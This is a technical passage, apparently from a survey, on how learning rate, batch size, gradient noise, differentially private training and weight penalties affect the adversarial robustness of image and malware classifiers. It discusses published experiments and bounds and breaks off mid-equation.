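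Suppose a developer trains with $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 128$, a ratio of about 0.00078. Raising the batch size to 2,048 cuts the ratio sixteenfold, to about 0.00005. A learning rate of 1.6 would restore it, but steps that large may make training unstable. The larger batch also reduces the number of steps in one pass over 50,000 examples from 391 to 25. If the developer keeps the learning rate and the number of passes fixed, the new model is trained with less gradient noise and for fewer steps, so comparing it with the old one cannot show which change caused any difference.

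### From the noise scale to the response to inputs

The usual explanation is that these settings could affect robustness through sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights. Near a minimum with sharpness $s$, moving the weights a small distance $r$ in the steepest direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}sr^2$. According to this explanation, a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$, leads training to flatter solutions, the outputs of flatter models change more gradually with the input, and an attacker needs a larger change to the input to flip the label.

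The effect of the learning rate on sharpness is easy to prove for a bowl-shaped loss. When the bowl has sharpness (curvature) $s$, gradient descent on the full training set with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta s$ at each step. If $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the weights overshoot by more each time and never settle. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out bowls sharper than 20, whereas a rate of 0.0001 allows a sharpness of up to 20,000. For real networks the evidence is experimental. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) cites studies in which sharpness was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, and tended to fall as $\eta/B$ rose, where $B$ is the batch size.

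The step from weights to inputs has a partial proof. The first layer of a network multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an attacker changes $x$ by $\delta$, the network responds exactly as it would to the original input with slightly different weights:

$$W(x+\delta) = (W+\Delta W)\,x, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W\delta\, x^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}, \qquad \lVert \Delta W\rVert \le \frac{\lVert W\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

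If a loss tolerates small changes to the weights, there is therefore some reason to expect it to tolerate small changes to the input, but no guarantee. Sharpness describes the average loss over all training examples, and a weight change that flips the label of one example may hardly affect that average. The factor $\lVert W\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$ can also be large. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) give a counterexample in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*. The loss $(\theta x - y)^2$ has a curvature of $2x^2$ in the weight $\theta$ and $2\theta^2$ in the input $x$, so either can be large while the other is small. They conclude that no general link exists, even though flatter networks were also more robust in their own experiments.

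A theorem also connects smoothness in the inputs to robustness. Let $c$ be the extra loss needed to flip the label, $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and $\sigma$ the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Zimmer and Karame use a bound on the size of any successful change, which rests on a local quadratic approximation:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

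With $c = 1$ and $\lVert g\rVert = 2$, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.375 if the curvature is 0.5, and at least 0.125 if it is 1.5. The lower minimum is a weaker guarantee, but it does not prove that a smaller change will succeed.

### Image experiments from 2018 to 2020

Yao and colleagues trained image classifiers with different batch sizes and otherwise identical conditions, without weight decay or dropout. They trained each until its training loss was 0.001 or lower, so the large-batch models were not simply unfinished. They then attacked the models with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step and shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. For one CIFAR-10 network and a shift of 0.02, they found:

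| Batch size | Sharpness | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.7% | 30.4% |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.3% | 32.6% |
| 256 | 3.34 | 78.5% | 20.0% |
| 512 | 16.88 | 79.3% | 12.9% |
| 2,048 | 80.18 | 77.3% | 3.8% |

Developers cannot detect the difference in robust accuracy from clean accuracy alone. A developer who chose the batch size with the highest clean accuracy would have picked 512 from the eight sizes tested, but that model had less than half the robust accuracy of the one trained with batches of 64. In a second CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy fell from 38% to 16% as the batch size rose from 256 to 2,048.

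The absolute figures are probably too high. Yao and colleagues report no difference between the one-step attack and a ten-step version in this experiment, but for another network in the same paper, accuracy was 15.3% under the one-step attack and 4.5% under the ten-step attack.

Yao and colleagues' measurements also conflict with the smoothness explanation. On test images, the model trained with batches of 512 had a smaller input gradient than the one trained with batches of 32 (10.4 against 23.6) and a lower input curvature (100 against 235). By that explanation, it should have been harder to fool, but its robust accuracy was lower (12.9% against 31.2%). They suggest that large batches produce less stable decision boundaries, which neither measurement captures.

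In *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019) suspected that the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered more than the batch size. They first repeated the experiment with the original settings and saw the same downward trend, although their accuracies differed. Then they kept $\eta/B$ at 0.00015625, using a learning rate of 0.01 for batches of 64 and 0.32 for batches of 2,048. Robust accuracy and sharpness then stayed roughly constant across batch sizes. This held for several networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and for both the one-step attack and a multi-step attack.

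They also found an exception to the idea that sharper models are less robust. At a fixed learning rate, one of their networks became both sharper and more robust on Fashion-MNIST as the batch size rose. More momentum usually gave flatter and more robust models at a fixed learning rate, but had little effect at a fixed ratio.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, because their best robust accuracy came from a fairly large batch. Gowal and colleagues used adversarial training and tested on CIFAR-10 with a much stronger set of attacks. Robust accuracy was 50.80% with batches of 128, 50.74% with 256, 51.68% with 512 and 50.60% with 1,024.

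A batch size of 512 gained 0.88 points over 128, but the batch sizes on either side of 512 did slightly worse than 128, so the gain is not part of a trend. It is larger than the usual variation, since ten runs at 128 varied by ±0.23 points, but it is also the best result of three alternatives. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 extra images, robust accuracy rose steadily with batch size, from 56.71% at 128 to 58.41% at 1,024.

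The three sets of results are compatible once the learning rate is taken into account. According to Kamath and colleagues, Yao and colleagues kept it fixed, so $\eta/B$ fell by a factor of 128 between the smallest and largest batches. When Kamath and colleagues prevented that fall, most of the loss of robustness disappeared. Gowal and colleagues' scaling rule halves the ratio between batch sizes of 128 and 256 and keeps it constant above that, so gradient noise never dropped steeply in their experiments. Adversarial training also directly trains models to respond stably to changed inputs, so gradient noise may matter less. Batch size still has effects apart from the learning rate, as Gowal and colleagues point out. Networks like theirs use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output by its mean and spread over the batch, and larger batches make those statistics more precise.

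The batch size used for the attack can distort such comparisons too. In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, Redgrave and Crum (2023) attacked one image classifier with a success rate of 94.54% when they generated adversarial images one at a time, but 85.47% when they generated them in batches of 128. The rate fell because standard software averages the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by 128 and makes some values too small to represent accurately. Summing the losses instead removed the problem. A researcher who attacks each model with the batch size used to train it could therefore make large-batch models look more robust than they are.

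### Opposite effects on transfer and query attacks

The early experiments gave the attacker full access to the model, but Zimmer and Karame studied attackers without it. Their transfer attack optimises an image against ten substitute models at once and then tries it on the target. Their query attack, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and uses the target's output scores to decide which changes to keep, with a limit of 500 queries per image. Both attacks may change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 intensity levels.

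The target was usually a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 passes, with 20% of the training data set aside for validation. The default settings were a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 128, a momentum of 0.9 and a weight penalty, or weight decay, of 0.0005. Zimmer and Karame varied one setting at a time, averaged three runs for each value and attacked 1,000 test images. For a single model, the learning rate had these effects:

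| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 made the model much harder to fool with transfer attacks, but it halved robust accuracy against query-based attacks and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 12 percentage points. An attacker who can use either method will use the one that works better, so robust accuracy against that attacker can be at most 13% at the lowest rate, 20% at 0.001 and 0% at the default.

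Zimmer and Karame attribute the contrast to smoothness. A query attack probes the target directly, so it should need larger changes if the target responds smoothly to its inputs. A transfer attack relies on the target responding like the substitute models, which are typically smooth. In their account, a low learning rate produces a less smooth target whose gradients point in different directions from the substitutes' gradients, so changes that fool the substitutes fail against the target.

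They support the claim about transfer attacks with a bound on the probability that an attack transfers. The part of the bound that belongs to the target is

$$\frac{\xi}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon M\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\xi$ is the target's average loss, $\ell_{\min}$ its smallest loss for any wrong label, $\varepsilon$ the attacker's limit, $M$ the largest input gradient, $S$ the highest similarity between the gradients of the target and the substitutes, and $\sigma$ the target's largest input curvature. A less smooth target has a larger $\sigma$. That shrinks the denominator and raises the bound, which is the opposite of what Zimmer and Karame conclude from it. Less similar gradients do lower the bound, but only slightly. If $S$ fell from 0.25 to 0, the factor in brackets would fall from 1.79 to 1.71.

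The measurements support the explanation better than the bound does. On 100 images, models trained at lower learning rates had higher input curvature. On the 10,000 test images, the median cosine similarity between a target's gradients and those of a substitute trained at the default rate was about 0.25 for targets trained at high rates and close to 0 for those trained at the lowest. A value near 0 means the two gradients are unrelated. This pattern is consistent with the transfer results and doesn't require the claim that lack of smoothness is itself protective.

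Incomplete training may also be part of the cause. The lowest learning rate is a thousandth of the default, but the maximum number of passes is the same. The drop in clean accuracy suggests that the model was still learning when training ended, so it could differ from fully trained substitutes for reasons unrelated to the sharpness of its final solution. Training every model to the same loss, as Yao and colleagues did, would help separate these explanations.

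### Batch size, momentum and weight decay in the same study

Against the transfer attack, increasing the batch size had a similar effect to lowering the learning rate. A single model's robust accuracy was 0% with batches of up to 256, 2% with 512, 12% with 1,024 and 27% with 2,048. Clean accuracy was still 91% with batches of 2,048. Against the query attack, robust accuracy varied between 28% and 36% with no clear trend.

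The same default model appears in the results for all four settings, but its robust accuracy under the query attack is given as 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. Differences of a few points between settings therefore mean little, though the fall from 26% to 13% with a lower learning rate is larger than this spread.

The batch results also test how much $\eta/B$ explains. A batch size of 2,048 with a learning rate of 0.1 has the same ratio as a batch size of 128 with a learning rate of 0.00625. Over the same number of passes, the learning rates also add up to the same total. If only noise scale and training length mattered, models trained with these two settings should resist transfer attacks about equally. The large-batch model reached 27%, but models trained with batches of 128 reached 5% at a learning rate of 0.004 and 1% at 0.008. Batch normalisation, early stopping or the length of single steps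 might account for the difference. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot work out a model's robustness from the ratio alone.

Varying momentum between 0.8 and 0.95 did not affect any model. This is unsurprising because that range changes the effective step size only fourfold, while the tested learning rates span a factor of 4,000. At a momentum of 0.99, clean accuracy fell to 84% and robust accuracy under the query attack fell to 17%.

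Weaker weight decay improved robustness to transfer attacks, but not steadily. Robust accuracy rose from 0% at the default to 18% at 0.000008 and 41% at 0.000004, then fell to 16% at 0.000001. For a single model, stronger weight decay did not consistently improve robustness to query attacks, although Zimmer and Karame conclude that it does improve it. At 0.01, the strongest setting, robust accuracy under the query attack was only 16% and clean accuracy was 79%.

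The paper also tests groups of models whose outputs are averaged. In one version, three to seven models each learned from a separate share of the training data. With default settings, a group of seven such models had 63% robust accuracy against transfer attacks, 41% against query attacks, and 86% clean accuracy. The paper's headline gains, "up to 64%" against transfer and "up to 28%" against queries, are percentage-point differences between the best and worst learning rates for groups of this kind.

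The pattern was similar on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, but the trade-off was worse. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but reduced it against query attacks from 34% to 12%. Clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%.

### The joint search and adversarial training

Because different settings work best against the two attacks, Zimmer and Karame used a genetic algorithm to search for a compromise. They tested 100 combinations of the four settings, aiming for high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy against whichever attack did more damage. For a single model, the recommended combination had a clean accuracy of 87% and a robust accuracy of 51% against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks. The earlier experiments, which varied one setting at a time, averaged 92%, 8% and 28% respectively.

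The gain against query attacks is too small to distinguish from the variation between identical models, so the search mainly found protection against transfer attacks. The figures are also probably somewhat too favourable, because they come from the best of 100 attempts. The winning settings were a learning rate of 0.129, a batch size of 1,024, a momentum of 0.87 and a weight decay of 0.00002. This learning rate is slightly above the default, so protection against transfer attacks doesn't require the low rates that worked best when the learning rate was varied alone.

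Adversarial training did much better, with a robust accuracy of 69% against transfer attacks and 68% against query attacks. Its clean accuracy was 86%, nearly the same as the tuned model's. Zimmer and Karame recommend tuning because it takes little computing time. Adversarial training can take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor for each model, whereas their tuned models needed an average of 41 passes over the data, compared with 186 for the default settings. That comparison leaves out the time spent training the 100 candidates.

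### The attacker's substitute models

All ten substitutes in the transfer attack were trained with default settings. The appendix contains no test in which the attacker also tunes these settings, and its gradient comparison uses a substitute trained at the default learning rate too. The 48% and 51% therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know or guess how the developer trained the target.

A better-informed attacker could train some substitutes with low learning rates or large batches. This would remove much of the protection if models trained that way resemble each other, but some would remain if their gradients differ from one another as much as they differ from those of default models. Zimmer and Karame's data are not enough to tell which is true. Researchers could find out by training substitutes and targets at each of several learning rates and testing the attack on every pair. Until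 then, developers should assume that the protection depends partly on keeping the training settings secret.

Attackers of security classifiers may have very good substitute models. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines Magika, a classifier that identifies file types so that Gmail's malware detection system can send each file to a suitable specialist detector. The researchers made malware that Magika misidentified, so that it would not be sent to the right detector. These files also fooled Google's production classifier, and the researchers worked with Gmail's researchers to produce samples that evaded the entire system. If an attacker can obtain a model that was trained the same way as the target, unusual training settings no longer make the two models different.

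### Malware and intrusion data

There seems to be no good experiment that varies the batch size or learning rate of a malware or intrusion detector and attacks each resulting model. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2025) compares how network depth affects robustness for intrusion data and for images, and its design could be adapted. A similar comparison for batch size would directly test whether the image results carry over. There are several reasons to doubt that they would.

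The smoothness argument concerns small changes, such as shifting each pixel by 3% of its range. An attacker who adds a property to an Android application changes a binary feature from 0 to 1. The curvature of the loss at the original input may be a poor predictor of the loss after one such jump, let alone twenty. The attacker also cannot make every kind of change. The DREBIN attack did not allow removing properties, so a model could respond smoothly on average and still be very sensitive to the few additions that matter.

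Batch size also affects rare classes and features in ways that hardly arise with CIFAR-10, where every class is equally common. Only 4.3% of the DREBIN applications are malicious, so about a quarter of randomly drawn batches of 32 would contain no malware, compared with fewer than one in 200 batches of 128. Grosse and colleagues avoided this by fixing the share of malware in each batch, but the choice of share also changed how easily their detector could be evaded. A network address that occurs in ten of the 129,013 applications would appear in about 1% of batches of 128 and 7% of batches of 1,000. Its weight therefore changes in occasional jumps, which a single noise scale describes poorly.

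How the learning rate should change with batch size also depends on the optimiser. Unlike plain stochastic gradient descent, Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. Noise then affects both the direction and the length of the step, so multiplying the learning rate by sixteen no longer compensates for a batch sixteen times larger.

The image results are a reason to include batch size and learning rate in robustness tests of security classifiers, but they don't show which values to choose. Even for images, the choice between high and low values depends on whether the attacker works from substitute models or from the target's own outputs. The CIFAR-10 results would favour a high learning rate against Steverson and colleagues' log-line generator, which learns from the detector's scores, and a low one against a malware author working offline with a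 substitute.

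## Noise added to the gradient

Small batches make the gradient noisy as a by-product of sampling. Developers can also add noise on purpose, by drawing a random number for every weight at every step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\hat{g}_t + \tau z_t), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\hat{g}_t$ is the average gradient of the batch, $z_t$ is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and $\tau$ sets the size of the noise. The added noise has the same spread for every weight, whereas batch noise depends on the data, so a weight that no training example affects receives no batch noise.

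### One step of private training

The best-known method of this kind, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), is meant to stop a model from revealing its training data. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), companies including Google and Meta have used it, and Meta publishes an open-source implementation.

DP-SGD computes the gradient $g_i$ of each example separately and clips it, which means shortening any gradient longer than a bound $C$ to length $C$. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to each weight's total, and divides by the batch size:

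$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \sigma C z_t\right)$$

The noise on the average gradient is therefore $\tau = \sigma C/B$.

Suppose a model has two weights and a batch has two examples, with clipping threshold $C = 1$, noise scale $\sigma = 1$ and learning rate $\eta = 0.1$. The first gradient, $(3, 4)$, has length 5, so clipping shortens it to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The second, $(-0.6, 0)$, has length 0.6, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Their sum is $(0, 0.8)$. If the noise draw is $(0.5, -0.3)$, the total becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$, the average is $(0.25, 0.25)$, and the weights change by $(-0.025, -0.025)$. Ordinary training would have changed them by $(-0.12, -0.2)$. Clipping without noise would have changed them by $(0, -0.04)$, so clipping alone changes the direction of the step as well as its length.

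Together, clipping and noise provide a guarantee called differential privacy. For any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and any set $K$ of possible trained models,

$$P[\theta(S) \in K] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\theta(S') \in K] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, replacing one example hardly changes which models training is likely to produce. Clipping limits how far one example can move the weights, and noise hides that movement.

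DP-SGD limits how much each training example can influence the model, whereas randomised smoothing adds noise to the input at prediction time and certifies that limited changes to that input cannot change the label. The mathematics overlaps, but one guarantee does not imply the other. In image experiments, *Augment then Smooth* (2023) found that DP-SGD alone did not give satisfactory certified robustness, but that adding Gaussian noise to the training images and smoothing the finished classifier did.

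### From one example's influence to the train-test gap

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *What You See is What You Get* that limiting each training example's influence also limits the difference between a model's behaviour on training data and on new data. If we replace a randomly chosen training example $z$ with a fresh one and train again, the probability that the model labels $z$ correctly hardly changes, because one example has little influence. The retrained model has never seen $z$, so average accuracy on training examples must be close to average accuracy on new ones.

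The same reasoning works for any measurement between 0 and 1, including accuracy after an attack. Kulynych and colleagues show that differential privacy limits the average gap to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

If $\delta$ is negligible, the bound on the gap is 5 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 46 points at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 76 points at $\varepsilon = 2$. Many image experiments use an $\varepsilon$ of 2 or more, where the guarantee rules out very little. Measured gaps can be much smaller than the bound.

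Like the guarantee for held-out data, the theorem covers only samples from one distribution, so it does not apply to a malware family released after training. Suppose a detector catches 90% of its training malware after a tool has added manifest entries to it. With a strong enough privacy guarantee, the detector should catch nearly the same share of new malware from the same distribution after the same tool has modified it. For a second tool that copies entries from a popular game, the theorem again guarantees only that the detection rates on training malware and new malware will be close. Both rates could be 5%, even though the detector catches 90% of the training malware modified by the first tool.

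### Smaller gaps and higher accuracy

Kulynych and colleagues tested gradient noise in adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to withstand changes of up to 8 out of 255 intensity levels per pixel, with noise levels from 0 to 0.01. They left out clipping because they cared more about accuracy than privacy, so these models have no formal privacy guarantee.

Without noise, robust accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images. Every noise level tested cut that gap to less than 10 points. Noise at a level of 0.0005 raised robust accuracy on the test images, but accuracy fell as the noise grew. The best result was comparable to that of early stopping, which ends training before robust accuracy on new images declines. A developer who already stops early therefore has little reason to expect a further gain from noise, and the experiment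 does not show whether the gain would carry over to a different kind of attack.

The gap between training and test accuracy can be misleading, because it can shrink when training accuracy falls as well as when test accuracy rises. In another of their experiments, on the celebrity portraits of CelebA, only 1,387 of the roughly 163,000 training images showed blond men. Ordinary training without regularisation reached 99% accuracy on these images and 42% on test images of the same group. DP-SGD reached 41% and 29%, which reduced the gap from 57 points to 12 but made the classifier worse on new images of blond men. A private method that also oversampled rare groups reached 96% on the training images and 85% on the test images.

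Kulynych and colleagues compared gradient noise with a weight penalty, but none of their tests involved attempts to evade the classifier. Their closest dataset to security data was CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They used three training methods designed to help the group with the lowest accuracy. Replacing the penalty with noise raised accuracy on that group from 64.3% to 71.9%, from 65.7% to 69.9% and from 67.3% to 71.3%. On a set of wildlife photographs, however, the same change lowered one method's score from 67.3% to 56.4%.

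### Private training under attack

*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) compared ordinary and private networks on MNIST. Private training used $\sigma = 1.3$, $C = 1$ and batches of 256, so the noise on the average gradient was about 0.005. Without an attack, accuracy was 99.1% for the ordinary network and 96.5% for the private one. The gap was much larger under a 40-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 10% of its range, with accuracies of 80.4% and 60.9%.

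Private training also made the network less accurate on corrupted images that were not designed to fool it. Average accuracy across 31 kinds of corruption fell from 90.7% to 74.7%, and accuracy on brightened images fell from 96.7% to 27.6%. On CIFAR-10, private training lowered accuracy on clean images by 11.2 points, and Tursynbek and colleagues considered a comparison under attack uninformative.

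They also found an apparent exception on MNIST. With very large clipping bounds, and therefore much more noise, private networks kept more of their accuracy under strong one-step attacks. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested such networks with an attack that needs no gradients. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original, using only the model's decisions. For two small networks, it found a successful change of length 1 or less at these rates:

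| Clipping bound $C$ | Noise $\sigma C$ | Attack success, LeNet | Attack success, custom network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 38.0% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 41.2% | 17.0% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 40.9% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 13 | 57.2% | 86.9% |
| 10 | 30 | 91.5% | 93.6% |

The rows without noise isolate the effect of clipping, which was inconsistent. Clipping made LeNet easier to fool and hardly affected the custom network, but when the attacker could make changes of length 2, it made both networks harder to fool than ordinary training did. With $C = 1$, the attack's success rate fell from 79.4% to 71.3% for LeNet and from 83.2% to 65.2% for the custom network. Adding a little noise had little effect, but once $\sigma C$ reached 6.5, attacks succeeded far more often on both networks.

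Boenisch and colleagues attacked only images that each model had labelled correctly, so the loss of accuracy on clean images does not directly affect these rates. It may still affect them indirectly, since a poorly trained model is likely to have more correctly labelled images close to its decision boundary.

The custom network with the most noise had looked robust. A gradient attack against it stalled after about ten steps, even though the attack could make changes of length up to 8.4. The boundary attack then fooled the same model 93.6% of the time with changes of length 1 or less. Boenisch and colleagues attribute the earlier result to gradient masking, since many of the network's gradients were zero and others were extremely large. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites their work for a rise in attack success from 19% to 95%, but describes the attacks as membership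 inference, which tries to find out whether an example was in the training data. The figures match the boundary attack's success rates on ordinary and masked networks.

### Tuning the clipping bound and learning rate

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that earlier studies chose poor settings. They trained only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained image network on CIFAR-10. At the same privacy level ($\varepsilon = 2$), raising the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 increased clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7% but cut robust accuracy from 81.0% to 27.0%. The best robust accuracy from ordinary training was 79.6%, with 94.3% clean accuracy.

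Bu and Zhang chose the clipping bound and learning rate based on robust accuracy against changes of up to 2 intensity levels, then tried other attacks. Against changes of up to 4 levels, robust accuracy was 68.9% with private training and 53.6% with ordinary training. Under a strong attack that limited the total length of the change instead of each pixel's change, the figures were 72.0% and 62.9%. This is some evidence that settings tuned against one attack can also work against others. However, all the attacks used the model's gradient, unlike the one that exposed masking on MNIST.

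The advantage may also depend on training only the last layer. When Bu and Zhang trained all the layers of a ResNet-18 on CelebA, robust accuracy at 2 levels was about 1% with or without privacy, although they had not carefully tuned these settings for robustness. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training without privacy reached 83.1% robust accuracy at 4 levels and 93.4% clean accuracy, considerably better than private training.

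In their theory, the benefit comes from clipping rather than noise. The theory covers a linear classifier that learns only the threshold between two classes, one more varied than the other. In ordinary training, the more varied class produces larger gradients, which shift the threshold in its favour. Clipping gives every example about the same influence, which moves the threshold back and can reduce errors when an attacker changes inputs from both classes.

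Attackers of security classifiers usually change only malicious inputs. If malware is more varied than benign software, the same shift makes the detector label fewer inputs malicious, which makes evasion easier. If benign software is more varied, the shift makes evasion harder but raises more false alarms. An operator could get either effect by moving the alarm threshold, without changing the training.

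Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, theorise that noise does harm because random steps add up in the weights and make the network respond to features unrelated to the class. For a two-layer network, they derive an upper limit on the loss under attack that includes a term proportional to the noise and to the square root of the number of steps. A higher limit does not prove a higher loss, but the loss did rise for some groups of inputs in their experiments on artificial data. Their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 include no ordinary network for comparison, so they cannot show how much private training contributed.

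### Noise on rare security features

The accumulation of noise could be worse for malware detectors than for image classifiers. If an Android property is absent from every application in a batch, the gradient for its weight in a linear detector is zero. Added noise moves that weight anyway. After $T$ steps, it has a random component with a standard deviation of about

$$s = \eta\,\tau\sqrt{T}$$

unless the data pull it back, which they rarely do for a property that few applications have. With a learning rate of 0.05, noise of 0.005 and 10,000 steps, $s$ is 0.025.

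On an ordinary application with 48 properties, these random components largely cancel and change the score by about $\sqrt{48}\,s$, or 0.17. An attacker who knows the weights can instead choose the 20 most useful of DREBIN's roughly 234,000 manifest properties. The 20 lowest of that many random draws average about $-4s$, so adding those properties lowers the score by about $80s$, or 2.0. In logistic regression, that can lower a program's estimated probability of being malicious from 88% to 50%. An attacker could therefore exploit meaningless features created by noise that hardly affects clean accuracy. This calculation leaves out everything the detector learns from the data, so an experiment is needed to measure the effect in a trained network.

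Clipping may cause a different problem by lowering the detector's accuracy on unusual malware families. An example from such a family often has a large gradient because the detector gets it wrong, and clipping reduces its influence most. The drop in accuracy for blond men in CelebA suggests that this could happen.

There seems to be no published experiment that trains malware detectors with DP-SGD and then tries to evade them. The closest work addresses a different problem or uses a different method. Tursynbek and colleagues describe 2019 research by Du, Jia and Song, who trained anomaly detectors with differential privacy to find unusual inputs and poisoned training data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses DP-SGD to certify image classifiers against backdoors, which attackers plant by tampering with the training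 data. A malware author who changes only the finished program does not alter that data. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* addresses evasion, but uses randomised smoothing instead of gradient noise.

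## Penalties and constraints on the weights

Weight decay shrinks a model's weights a little at every training step. For a linear classifier, the weights determine exactly how far an attacker can move the score, so weight penalties have a firmer theoretical link to robustness than dropout, batch size or gradient noise. But the right way to measure the size of the weights depends on what the attacker can change.

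### The worst case for a linear detector

A linear detector computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and labels an input malicious if the score is zero or more. Let $y$ be $+1$ for malicious inputs and $-1$ for benign ones. The margin $y f(x)$ is positive when the detector's label is correct, and the usual losses $\ell$ fall as the margin grows.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by at most $\varepsilon$. A change $\delta$ adds $y\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ to the margin. To make this as negative as possible, the attacker moves each feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction hurts, which takes $\varepsilon|w_i|$ off the margin. Over all features, this gives

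$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon}\; \ell\big(y f(x+\delta)\big) = \ell\big(y f(x) - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big), \qquad \lVert w\rVert_1 = \sum_i |w_i|$$

Training a linear detector on worst-case inputs is therefore the same as ordinary training with a weight penalty inside the loss. Other limits on the attacker lead to the same formula with a different norm:

| What the attacker must keep below ε | Largest drop in the margin |
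| --- | --- |
| The change in each feature (L∞) | ε × the sum of the absolute weights (L1 norm) |
| The Euclidean length of the whole change (L2) | ε × the Euclidean length of the weights (L2 norm) |
| The sum of all absolute changes (L1) | ε × the largest absolute weight (L∞ norm) |

If the sum of the changes is limited, the attacker does best to put the whole change into the feature with the largest weight. If features can only be 0 or 1, the attacker has to make 20 changes to 20 different features, so the last row gives an upper bound.

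Ordinary weight decay differs from this in two ways. It uses the squared L2 norm whatever the attack, and it adds the penalty outside the loss, where it keeps shrinking the weights even after every example is safely out of the attacker's reach. A penalty inside the loss stops having an effect at that point. Shrinking alone gives no protection, because halving $w$ and $b$ halves both the score and the attacker's effect on it, so the same attacks succeed. A penalty can help only by changing the weights relative to each other and to $b$.

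### Two detectors with the same L2 norm

Take two detectors with weights $(2,0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1,1)$. Both have an L2 norm of 2, so weight decay penalises them equally. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker can lower their scores on a malicious input by these amounts:

| Limit of 1 on | (2,0,0,0) | (1,1,1,1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The change in each feature | 2 | 4 |
| The Euclidean length of the change | 2 | 2 |
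| The sum of all changes | 2 | 1 |

An attacker who can change every feature slightly does more damage to the evenly weighted detector, while one who can fully change one feature does more damage to the other detector. Input dropout would not distinguish the two detectors on an input where all four features equal 1, because the variance it adds also depends on the squared weights.

The larger loss is not always the more dangerous one, even when the attacker can change every feature, because the effect of a loss depends on the starting score. With $b = 0$, an input that has only the first feature scores 2 on the first detector and 1 on the second. Changing every feature by 1 lowers these scores to 0 and −3. An input with all four features starts at 2 and 4, and the same attack lowers both scores to 0.

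### When an ordinary penalty matches an attack exactly

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a penalty outside the loss can also be exactly equivalent to protection against worst-case changes. Their result covers linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$. It assumes that no linear classifier labels all the training examples correctly, and that the attacker has a single budget $c$ for changes to all $m$ of them. Under these conditions, the following two problems are equivalent:

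$$\min_{w,b}\; \max_{\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^* \le c}\; \sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i - \delta_i) + b)\big)$$

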